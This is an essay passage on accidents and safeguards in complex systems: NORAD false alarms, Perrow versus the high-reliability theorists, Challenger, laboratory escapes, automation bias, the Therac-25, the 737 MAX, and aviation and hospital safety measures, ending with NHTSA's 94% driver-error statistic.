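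On 3 June a routine safeguard led to a worse failure. NORAD regularly sent messages to other command centres to check that the lines worked. These messages used the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip apparently failed and changed some of the zeros to twos, so the messages showed first 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD kept the computer running to find the fault, and three days later the computer sent out almost the same warning. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some crews started their engines again. GAO later put the cost of fixing the chip, the test procedures and the test facilities at more than $16 million. In 1985 GAO found that false events were still occurring.

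Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that more false alarms were possible but that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. These cases gave his argument some support, because each time people checked the warning against other sensors and found no sign of an attack. In June NORAD also kept its fighters on the ground, which suggests that it had learned something from November. Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* cites a Senate report from the time to reject the claim that the alarms nearly led to war.

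Sagan answered that the circumstances had been lucky. If an alarm had come during a crisis or a Soviet missile test, officers might have been more likely to believe it. There was also little time to check. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, recalled that during one alarm he was a minute from calling the president when he learned it was false. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, but the Arms Control Association gives 3 June 1980.

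Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. He added two explanations, which Perrow welcomed. People in large organisations can attend to only a few things at once, and each unit has its own interests to protect. Both make it harder to learn from a near miss. For example, an officer worried about his unit's reputation has good reason to blame a computer chip rather than the unit.

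### Could anything prove Perrow wrong?

La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had attacked a straw man. The Berkeley group had described how some organisations achieved long runs without disaster, but had never claimed that good organisation could prevent every accident. On this reading the theories barely conflict, since Perrow can be right that an accident will happen eventually and La Porte right that good practice can delay it for a very long time. But a government deciding whether to allow a technology needs to know roughly how long, and neither theory provides an estimate.

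A different objection to Perrow's theory is that it is hard to refute. If a complex, tightly coupled plant runs for thirty years without a serious accident, he can say that such accidents are rare and one has yet to happen. If a system becomes safer, he can say that it has become simpler or more loosely coupled, as he did about air traffic control, where fixed routes and spacing rules had given people more time to react.

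Experts also disagree about which disasters count as system accidents. Rochlin and colleagues wrote in 1987 that Bhopal, the 1984 chemical leak in India that killed thousands, and Chernobyl both met Perrow's criteria. Perrow later decided that neither was a system accident, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins made the same objection about Three Mile Island itself, where managers had missed earlier warnings. If accidents involving known but ignored faults are excluded, the theory applies to very few disasters.

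The objection is much weaker when the theory covers a group of plants. Researchers can score each plant for complexity and coupling in advance, then check whether high-scoring plants have more accidents. Perrow cites Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker, who did this for petrochemical plants and, he says, found support for his theory.

Perrow also took some evidence against his view seriously. Many computers failed at the start of 2000, but the failures stayed isolated. He credited much of this to earlier repairs, and he accepted that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. Catastrophe had also turned out to be harder to produce than he first supposed. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over twenty years that could have been as deadly, but none had the same combination of wind, crowded housing and lack of warning. Even so, after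 the Fukushima nuclear disaster, Perrow (2011) maintained that such accidents were inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems.

### How damage became acceptable before *Challenger*

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where two rubber O-rings should have formed a seal. Perrow considered the accident plainly avoidable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the launch decision, agreed that it was a mistake but wanted to know why competent people had not seen it as one.

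In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she reconstructed how their standard had shifted:

1. The designers expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings at all.
2. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They investigated, and tests showed that a ring could still seal with much deeper erosion. They accepted the damage as a risk within a safety margin.
3. Damage became frequent in 1984. Since it stayed within the margin, engineers came to expect it.
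4. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, they found that gas had blown past the first ring in two joints. A flight in April did still worse damage, and the backup ring eroded too. NASA placed a formal restriction on launches, and a manager then waived it before each flight, as the procedures allowed.
5. On the night before *Challenger*'s launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching at any temperature below the previous low of 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled them.

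Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a departure from safe practice because nothing bad has yet followed. She found that the people involved had largely followed NASA's rules. They wrote reports, held reviews and obtained the right signatures. A required review can't help much if the reviewers already regard the damage as normal. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which applies the idea to AI companies, says that schedule pressure at NASA had also reversed the burden of proof, so that engineers had to show that a flight was unsafe rather than that it was safe.

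The successful flights were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. *Challenger* was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. By the 3/n rule, the 24 earlier flights without a disaster rule out only a failure rate above roughly 12%, even if every flight carried the same risk.

The engineers' evidence on temperature was also incomplete, because they had compared only the flights with damaged rings. Anyone at the meeting could have compared all the flights in a few minutes. The presidential commission that investigated the accident did so, and found damage on 3 of the 20 flights launched at 66°F or above and on all 4 of the colder ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was less than 0.5%.

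Perrow thought Vaughan put too much weight on culture and too little on power, since managers had overruled engineers who objected. Kroll and colleagues likewise stress that people in several teams at NASA and its contractors already knew of the danger. Vaughan's account fits the years of drift better than the night before the launch, when the engineers saw the danger but lost the argument.

Choosing cases after a disaster is also a problem. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their three cases, including *Challenger*, can show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Perrow similarly complained that accident investigators find two suspicious conditions at a plant that exploded but never visit the plants that had both and did not explode. Normalisation of deviance is therefore a good reason to re-examine a run of successes, but not a way to calculate the chance of a disaster.

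### When pathogens got out of the laboratory

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes rely heavily on engineered barriers, such as ventilated cabinets inside sealed rooms with filtered air. Several escapes between 1978 and 2014 show how people can bypass these barriers, usually during ordinary work.

The last person known to have caught smallpox naturally fell ill in Somalia in October 1977. In August 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught it at work, one floor above a laboratory where researchers were studying the virus. She died in September. An official inquiry led by Reginald Shooter found that laboratory staff had handled the virus outside their safety cabinet. The inquiry thought the virus had most likely reached her through a service duct, but a court later acquitted the university, and the route remains uncertain. Parker had last been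 vaccinated in 1966. That year, another photographer at the medical school had caught a mild form of smallpox, and no formal inquiry seems to have followed.

SARS, a severe lung disease, escaped from laboratories in three places soon after the epidemic of 2003 had ended. A different step failed each time:

- In Singapore, in the late summer of 2003, a student was working on West Nile virus. Someone had let the SARS virus contaminate the sample, so the student did not know it was there.
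- In Taiwan that December, a scientist in a maximum-containment laboratory found spilled waste inside a sealed chamber. He sprayed it with alcohol, opened the chamber and cleaned it up by hand.
- In Beijing in early 2004, researchers took virus that they believed they had killed into an ordinary laboratory, without properly checking that it was dead. Nine people fell ill, and the mother of one researcher died.

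The Beijing mistake happened again ten years later at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. In June 2014 a high-security CDC laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with acid to kill them. Staff checked a sample after 24 hours, saw no growth, and sent the material to less secure laboratories. About a week later someone noticed bacteria growing on a plate that had stayed in the incubator. Dozens of workers might have been exposed, though none fell ill. The CDC's own investigation found that the scientists had no approved written plan and used a method that nobody had shown to work on anthrax spores.

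In Beijing and Atlanta, somebody declared the material safe and carried it out through an intact barrier. A stronger barrier would not have prevented this, but a longer wait or a test by someone else might have. Using a harmless strain would have been better still, because it would have posed no danger even if the treatment failed. The CDC investigators noted that the Atlanta experiment could have used one.

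These escapes don't fit either theory well. Most were simple failures, involving no unexpected interactions, of the kind Perrow thought people could prevent. But they happened at respected institutions with trained staff, which is reason to doubt that expertise is enough. We can infer little from them about how often containment fails, because nobody has a reliable count of how often laboratories handled such microbes without an escape.

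### What each side can claim

Perrow and Sagan can fairly claim that safeguards sometimes create new dangers, as the bomber at Thule and the messages that tested NORAD's lines did. Both were meant to make the warning system more reliable. They can also fairly claim that even a powerful organisation with a strong interest in safety may be slow to learn. The record does not show that every complex, tightly coupled system will have a catastrophe within a given period, so it cannot by itself justify giving up a technology. That decision also depends on how bad the worst accident could be and what society would lose without the technology.

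The high-reliability researchers have good evidence that ordinary people can do extremely dangerous work with very few serious accidents. Their evidence is strongest where crews repeat a task often, see their mistakes quickly and can stop work without being punished. It is much weaker for a disaster that has never happened, where people can learn only from near misses. The Berkeley studies also do not show exactly how much each habit helped, because they did not compare the carriers with similar ships that lacked those habits.

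The two schools agree most clearly on air traffic control, where rules keep aircraft a few miles apart, which gives a controller time to notice a mistake and correct it. Perrow described these rules as a way to loosen the coupling, and Rochlin and colleagues saw in them a deliberate decision to stay well away from the limit.

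## How automation moved errors from operators to designers, 1983 to 2019

Aircraft carriers surround each dangerous task with people who can catch a mistake. Many other industries have instead tried handing the task to a machine, so that there are fewer people to make mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this can leave the remaining operators with a harder job than before. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

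### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge began with designers who consider operators unreliable and try to do without them. She thought the designers' own errors could be a major source of trouble once a plant was running. She offered no figures, and people who had collected them were reluctant to publish because staff report some kinds of error more readily than others and experts may disagree about where an error began.

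Designers also leave operators every task they don't know how to automate. The operators' job is then usually to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge thought people were poorly suited to both.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, but after months of only watching, he may overshoot and have to correct himself, as a novice does. He also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge fades in the same way, and Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding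 to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time.

Operators also struggle to monitor automated systems. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings helps little, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If engineers installed a computer because it decides faster and uses more information than a person can, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. An automatic controller may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control.

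Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and, where a shutdown is simple and cheap, to shut themselves down. She recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or else practise on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than set responses to particular faults. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Some failures unfold within seconds, too fast for any operator, and she thought only a reliable automatic response could handle them. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

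She also found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions did not cover. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues similarly that safety engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, even though few of their procedures and devices would work unless people adapted them to the circumstances.

### Experiments on watching a machine

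Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people supervise an automatic monitor. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some of them, either high or low, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for the others. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed.

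When people only had to monitor, they caught the failures very efficiently. This suggests that competing tasks caused more of the missed failures than boredom did, although the half-hour sessions were too short to test Bainbridge's claim about longer watches. Parasuraman's later review with Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), likewise linked complacency to handling several tasks at once. It found complacency in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

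In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who had a computer aid with people who had none. Eighty students used a flight simulator in which 100 events required a response, such as pressing a button when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always right but the aid was not. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, even though the gauges contradicted them.

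Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The students actually underestimated the aid. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka records that they thought it was about 82% reliable, when it was 94% reliable. Professional pilots behaved similarly in another simulator. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, then wrote in a questionnaire that such a warning was not enough to diagnose a fire.

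In a follow-up experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Explaining automation bias to the students beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 out of six to 2.6, but not the number of unannounced events they missed. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no measurable effect on either kind of error, and neither did adding a second crew member. The second crew member also had multiplication problems to solve, so divided attention may partly explain the lack of effect. Even so, the result supports Swain and Guttmann's warning that a second checker often adds less protection than managers expect.

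The effect does not appear in every task. In one air traffic control simulation, researchers found no sign that an imperfect computer aid made people worse at spotting conflicts between aircraft.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Nancy Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. The fullest account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which Leveson and Clark Turner, both computer scientists, pieced together from lawsuits and regulators' files.

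The machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. X-rays required an electron beam about 100 times stronger, which struck a target and then passed through a filter. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient received an enormous dose.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. A single programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing code from an older machine, the Therac-6. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

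AECL repeatedly told hospitals that the machine could not have caused an overdose:

- In June 1985 a patient in Marietta, Georgia, felt a "red-hot sensation" during treatment. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could have fired without spreading its beam, and its engineers said that it could not. He later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads. A normal dose was about 200.
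- In July the machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators often did, and it stopped again. She tried four more times in all. AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the fault, and claimed that its repair had made the system at least 100,000 times safer.
- In December the machine in Yakima, Washington, overdosed another patient. AECL told the hospital that an overdose was impossible and that no other incidents had occurred.
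- In March 1986 it gave the same assurances to a hospital in Tyler, Texas, and suggested looking for an electrical problem. The hospital found none and put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later it overdosed a second patient there.

At Tyler, the operator typed X for X-rays by mistake and changed it to E for electrons so quickly that one part of the program did not register the change. The machine then fired a beam of X-ray strength with the turntable set for electrons. The active error was a typing slip that she had already corrected, and the latent condition was a flaw in how parts of the program shared information. The hospital's physicist and the operator, rather than AECL, worked out how to reproduce the malfunction.

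Operators also had little reason to take warnings seriously. One clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and the error messages were often just numbers that the operator's manual did not explain. One operator testified that she had become insensitive to them, a case of normalisation of deviance. Her instructors had told her the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

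A consultant recommended an independent check on the turntable in September 1985, and Canadian regulators asked for one that November. AECL did not install it. After a sixth overdose in January 1987, AECL announced several changes. Leveson and Turner describe one of them as a hardware circuit that stops the beam after a single unsafe pulse, whatever the software is doing. Thirty years later, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* that many engineers still had too much confidence in software, and that software often controlled the hardware backups they had kept.

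### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX was an update of an airliner first approved in 1967. Boeing was under pressure to compete with the new Airbus A320neo and gave the MAX larger, more efficient engines. At steep angles, these tended to push the nose up further, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

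The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it. An alert meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet.

Boeing relied on pilots to handle a malfunction, but it removed references to MCAS from their manual and wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the older 737 without simulator training. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists among the main causes Boeing's assumption that pilots unfamiliar with MCAS would cope. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a simulator test in which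 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop had miscalibrated one of the aircraft's sensors. Another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. With help from an extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, they cut the power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely.

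On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The pilots cut power to the stabiliser's motor, but they could not move the stabiliser by hand at the speed they were flying. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. American investigators thought the pilots' handling of the engines and trim had also contributed. Even if the investigators were right, the crew had to diagnose a designer's error within minutes while flying the aircraft.

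The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees do some of the certification work on its behalf. The FAA would need far more engineers to do everything itself, and the manufacturers' employees know the design well. But they depend on the manufacturer for their pay and careers, so they are less independent than an outside checker. The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about MCAS from the FAA, airlines and pilots, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. More thorough checking within the FAA might not have made up for the missing information.

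Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote its report, which strongly blames Boeing and the FAA. Both organisations suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee took this as evidence that the regulations were inadequate, since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice in less than five months.

### Did the error only move?

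The 1999 experiment allows a direct test, because the researchers counted every kind of error. From the averages in Skitka's report, one can work out how many errors a student made over the 100 events:

| Average errors per student | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 16.15 | 4.97 |
| 12 events where the aid was silent or wrong | 0.17 | 6.36 |
| All 100 events | 16.32 | 11.33 |

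The aid prevented about 11 errors per student and introduced about 6, so in this experiment it cut the total by roughly 30% rather than just moving errors elsewhere. If the students had kept trusting it as much, it would have had to be silent or wrong on more than a fifth of events to stop reducing the total. But the total does not measure harm. In a real cockpit, shutting down a healthy engine could matter more than several late radio calls.

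The Therac-25 injured patients after AECL replaced working hardware interlocks with software. Related faults in the Therac-20's software injured nobody because that machine still had its interlocks. In the experiment, students with the aid also kept all their gauges. Automation is more likely to reduce total harm when it adds to existing protection than when it replaces it. Aviation accident rates fell greatly over the decades in which cockpits became more automated, though automation was only one of many changes. The record therefore supports the claim that designers' errors become a larger share of those that remain, and counts against the claim that the total amount of error stays the same.

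A design error can do more harm than an operator's error because manufacturers copy it into every unit. A pilot's slip affects one flight, but every MAX carried the same MCAS. If a design fault caused an average of one crash in every 250,000 flights, a fleet of 10 aircraft that each made four flights a day would have a crash about every 17 years. A fleet of 400 would have one about every five months. If the manufacturer took 300 days after the first crash to find and correct the fault, the larger fleet could expect about two more crashes. Correcting it within 30 days would reduce this to about 0.2.

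A design correction, like a design error, is copied to every aircraft. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and does not activate MCAS if they disagree, which protects the fleet without requiring each pilot to react perfectly. The harm a design error does therefore depends heavily on how quickly an organisation admits to it. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond to a runaway stabiliser but let the MAX keep flying. That December, the FAA estimated in its own risk analysis that, without a correction, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

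### Safety as a problem of control

Leveson and Turner considered the Therac-25 unusual because its accidents involved coding errors, whereas most computer-related accidents come from flawed requirements. In those cases, the program does what its designers asked, but they overlooked some condition. MCAS is an example, since it responded to a false reading much as Boeing had designed it to. Making each part more reliable is not enough to prevent such accidents.

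Leveson, who later moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, therefore treats safety as a problem of control. People and machines have to keep a system within safe limits, and an accident means that their control was inadequate. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, looks for the ways this could happen before an accident. Applied to the Therac-25, it would go roughly as follows:

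1. Define the danger. Here, it is a strong beam firing while the turntable is out of position.
2. Map who controls what, and what information they receive. The software controls the beam, the operator instructs the software, AECL controls the design, and regulators oversee AECL.
3. Ask when each action would be unsafe. Turning on the beam is unsafe if the turntable is in the wrong place. Pressing "proceed" is unsafe if the patient has already had a dose that the display does not show.
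4. Ask why someone or something might take that action anyway. The software may hold the wrong position for the turntable. The operator may trust the display. Regulators may not know of earlier injuries, because American hospitals had no duty to report them.
5. Turn the answers into requirements. A separate sensor must confirm the turntable's position before the beam can fire, and hospitals must report injuries. American law added the second requirement in 1990.

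The method treats the typing slip, the software and the missing reports as parts of one problem, so analysts can address both engineering and institutional reform. It avoids invented probabilities like AECL's 1 in 100 billion, but it therefore cannot show how likely an accident is. Analysts can still overlook a dangerous situation, and they need managers who will act on what they find. Canadian regulators had asked AECL for an independent interlock months before the accidents at Tyler. At Boeing, an engineer asked colleagues in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but the aircraft entered service in 2017 with that weakness.

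## Fields in which safeguards did cut human error, 1976 to today

The two 737 MAX crashes interrupted a long improvement in airline safety. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates that airlines worldwide had one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22, a rate about 39 times lower. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–25.

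The five-year rate is a better guide than a single year, which can still look bad. In 2025, eight fatal accidents killed 394 people on board, about twice the five-year average, and two crashes accounted for more than three-quarters of those deaths.

Aircraft, engines and weather forecasts all improved over the same half-century, so nobody can say exactly how much each safeguard contributed. But earlier accidents show what several of the safeguards were meant to prevent.

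### How airlines learned from mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had thought a controller's clearance allowed them to descend at once. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

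The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It works like this:

1. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of something unsafe, which may be their own mistake.
2. Analysts read it, sometimes phone the reporter for details, and then remove anything that could identify the person.
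3. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards and adds the report to a public database.
4. If the FAA finds out about the violation some other way, a person who reported it within ten days normally escapes a fine or suspension. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

The FAA gives up the chance to punish some careless people in return for information it would not otherwise get. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not measure how often something happens. A rise in reports may mean more danger or more trust in the system.

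In December 1978, United flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The other two members of the flight crew knew that fuel was running low but did not warn him forcefully enough. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Airlines responded with crew resource management, training in which captains practise asking for information and junior officers practise challenging them.

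In Swain and Guttmann's terms, this training is meant to reduce the dependence between two people who check each other. If each pilot misses a fault 1% of the time, moving from high to low dependence cuts the chance that both miss it by a factor of about eight. Evaluations have mostly found better attitudes and better teamwork in simulators. Crashes are too rare for an ordinary trial to measure the training's effect on deaths.

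The crash of flight 514 also led the FAA to require ground-proximity warnings on airliners. The first version measured the height above the ground directly below, so it gave little notice of a steep mountain ahead. In 1995 American Airlines flight 965 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, seconds after the alarm sounded. An enhanced version, introduced the following year, compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and can warn the crew much earlier. Crews can still switch it off, as the pilots of a Sukhoi airliner did on a demonstration flight in Indonesia in 2012 because they thought the map was faulty. The aircraft hit a mountain.

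Collision warning devices on two aircraft exchange signals, estimate how soon the aircraft could collide, and tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. The United States required them on larger airliners by the end of 1993. In July 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, a controller told a Russian crew to descend while their device told them to climb. They obeyed the controller. The other crew followed their device and also descended, and the collision killed 71 people. A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision over Japan eighteen months earlier.

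Perrow could fairly count Überlingen as a case of a new safeguard interacting badly with an old one. But the remedy was simply to make clear in international rules that pilots should follow the device rather than the controller. A safeguard that creates a new kind of accident can still be worth having if people find the flaw and correct it.

Someone also has to investigate what went wrong, preferably someone outside the organisation at fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board has been independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975. It investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it does not certify aircraft or write the rules, so it can criticise the FAA without having to defend decisions of its own. Under international rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents rather than assign blame.

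States do not always follow those rules. IATA found that they had completed only 63% of the reports due on accidents between 2019 and 2023. Africa had both the lowest completion rate, at 19%, and the highest accident rate, but the two rates are only loosely related, and reports prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. Russia and its neighbours completed 81%, the most of any region, yet their airlines had more accidents per flight than the world average.

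### Connectors, catheters and checklists

A patient can die during an anaesthetic if someone attaches a cylinder of nitrous oxide where the oxygen should go. Since the 1950s, manufacturers have fitted anaesthetic machines with pins in a different pattern for each gas, which fit only the holes in the right cylinder. An anaesthetist who picks up the wrong cylinder, even when tired or distracted, normally cannot attach it.

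To refute the mildest of the pessimists' claims, a safeguard would have to make a whole class of error impossible. The pins come close, but worn or missing pins have let people attach the wrong cylinder, and builders have sometimes crossed the gas pipes behind a hospital wall, which the pins cannot prevent. Anaesthetists therefore also use a sensor that measures the oxygen in the gas itself, regardless of the label, and a pulse oximeter, a clip on the finger that estimates the oxygen in the blood. Harvard's teaching hospitals adopted minimum standards for monitoring in the mid-1980s, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists issued national ones in 1986.

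In a 2012 paper in *The Lancet*, the Canadian anaesthetist Daniel Bainbridge and his colleagues pooled 87 studies and estimated that deaths caused by anaesthesia alone fell from 357 per million operations before the 1970s to 34 per million in the 1990s and 2000s. Better drugs and training also contributed to the decline, and studies differ on which deaths to attribute to anaesthesia.

The effect of any single device is harder to show. A Danish trial published in 1993 randomly assigned 20,802 patients to surgery with or without a pulse oximeter. Staff with oximeters noticed far more episodes of low oxygen, but deaths and overall complications did not differ significantly between the two groups. That result is weaker evidence against oximeters than it sounds, because if anaesthesia causes a few dozen deaths per million, there would be only about one in a trial of that size, on average.

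Infections are common enough to count, so the evidence about them is better. Doctors in intensive care often put a catheter into a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. Pronovost, Needham and Berenholtz (2006), in *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU*, reported on a project in Michigan called Keystone, which promoted five practices:

- wash your hands;
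- cover the patient with a full sterile drape, and wear a gown, mask and gloves;
- clean the skin with chlorhexidine;
- avoid the vein in the groin where possible;
- take out any catheter the patient no longer needs.

The project made existing practices easier to follow and harder to skip by putting the supplies in one place, giving staff a checklist and letting nurses stop a doctor who missed a step. Pronovost and colleagues had data from 103 intensive care units, covering 375,757 days of catheter use. The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, reports that rates were still low 18 months after units had taken part.

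The study had no control group, and Pronovost accepted that the extra attention might have helped as much as the practices did. English hospitals later copied the project, starting in groups at different times. Their infection rates fell by about 60%, but rates were also falling in units that had not yet started. Some of Michigan's gain may therefore have come from a wider improvement. That would give the pessimists little support, because hospitals would still have cut the harm from human error.

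The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has a more mixed record. The surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the theatre. The items include confirming the patient's identity and operation and, later, counting the instruments. The original trial, published in 2009, compared 3,733 operations before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 afterwards, in eight hospitals around the world. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%. *Surgical checklists* reports these as reductions of 47% and 36%, but also describes problems in everyday use.

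A much larger test of the checklist followed in Ontario, which required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of it. David Urbach and colleagues compared operations in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted it. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports 109,341 patients before and 106,360 after. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a relative reduction of about 8.5%, which *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* notes was not statistically significant. The result is compatible with a true fall of up to about 20%, but not with one near 47%.

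Defenders of the checklist answered that the Ontario study had measured the effect of requiring the checklist, not of using it properly. Hospitals reported almost perfect compliance, but nobody checked whether surgeons stopped and listened or a nurse just ticked the boxes. Three months is also very little time to change how a team talks. Sceptics replied that the 2009 trial had probably overstated the benefit. It had no simultaneous control group, staff knew researchers were watching, and several of the hospitals started with much higher death rates than Ontario's, so they had more room to improve.

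Later studies have not settled the question. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 of them. In one American study it covers, infections after colorectal surgery halved, but deaths and the overall infection rate hardly changed. That study looked at infections in seven kinds of surgery, and seven independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 30% chance of producing at least one false positive.

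Sarewitz and Nelson's first rule explains much of the pattern. A pin that does not fit prevents the mistake almost by itself, while a checklist works only if people stop and speak up. A government that orders a hospital to buy machines with pins can therefore be fairly sure of the result. When Ontario ordered hospitals to report on their use of checklists, it mostly got the reports rather than the conversations the checklists were meant to prompt.

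### Why automation would not remove 94% of crashes

Driving is the closest of these cases to AI because a machine replaces the fallible person altogether. To argue for replacing drivers, companies and officials have often cited a statistic from *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a summary by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Investigators studied a sample of 5,470 crashes from 2005 to 2007 and assigned the "critical reason" to the driver in about 94% of them. NHTSA classed 41% of those drivers' errors as failures to notice something, 33% as bad decisions and 11% as poor handling of the car.

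The critical reason is the last failure in the chain of events before the crash. Stanford CIS (2013) quotes a warning in an earlier report from the same survey that the critical reason "may not be the cause of the crash" and does not imply fault. If a driver brakes too late at a junction with a hidden stop sign, the crash would be recorded as a driver error, though moving the sign might also have prevented it. NHTSA did not always follow its own advice. Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020) found that the regulator stated on its website that 94% of serious crashes "are due to human error".

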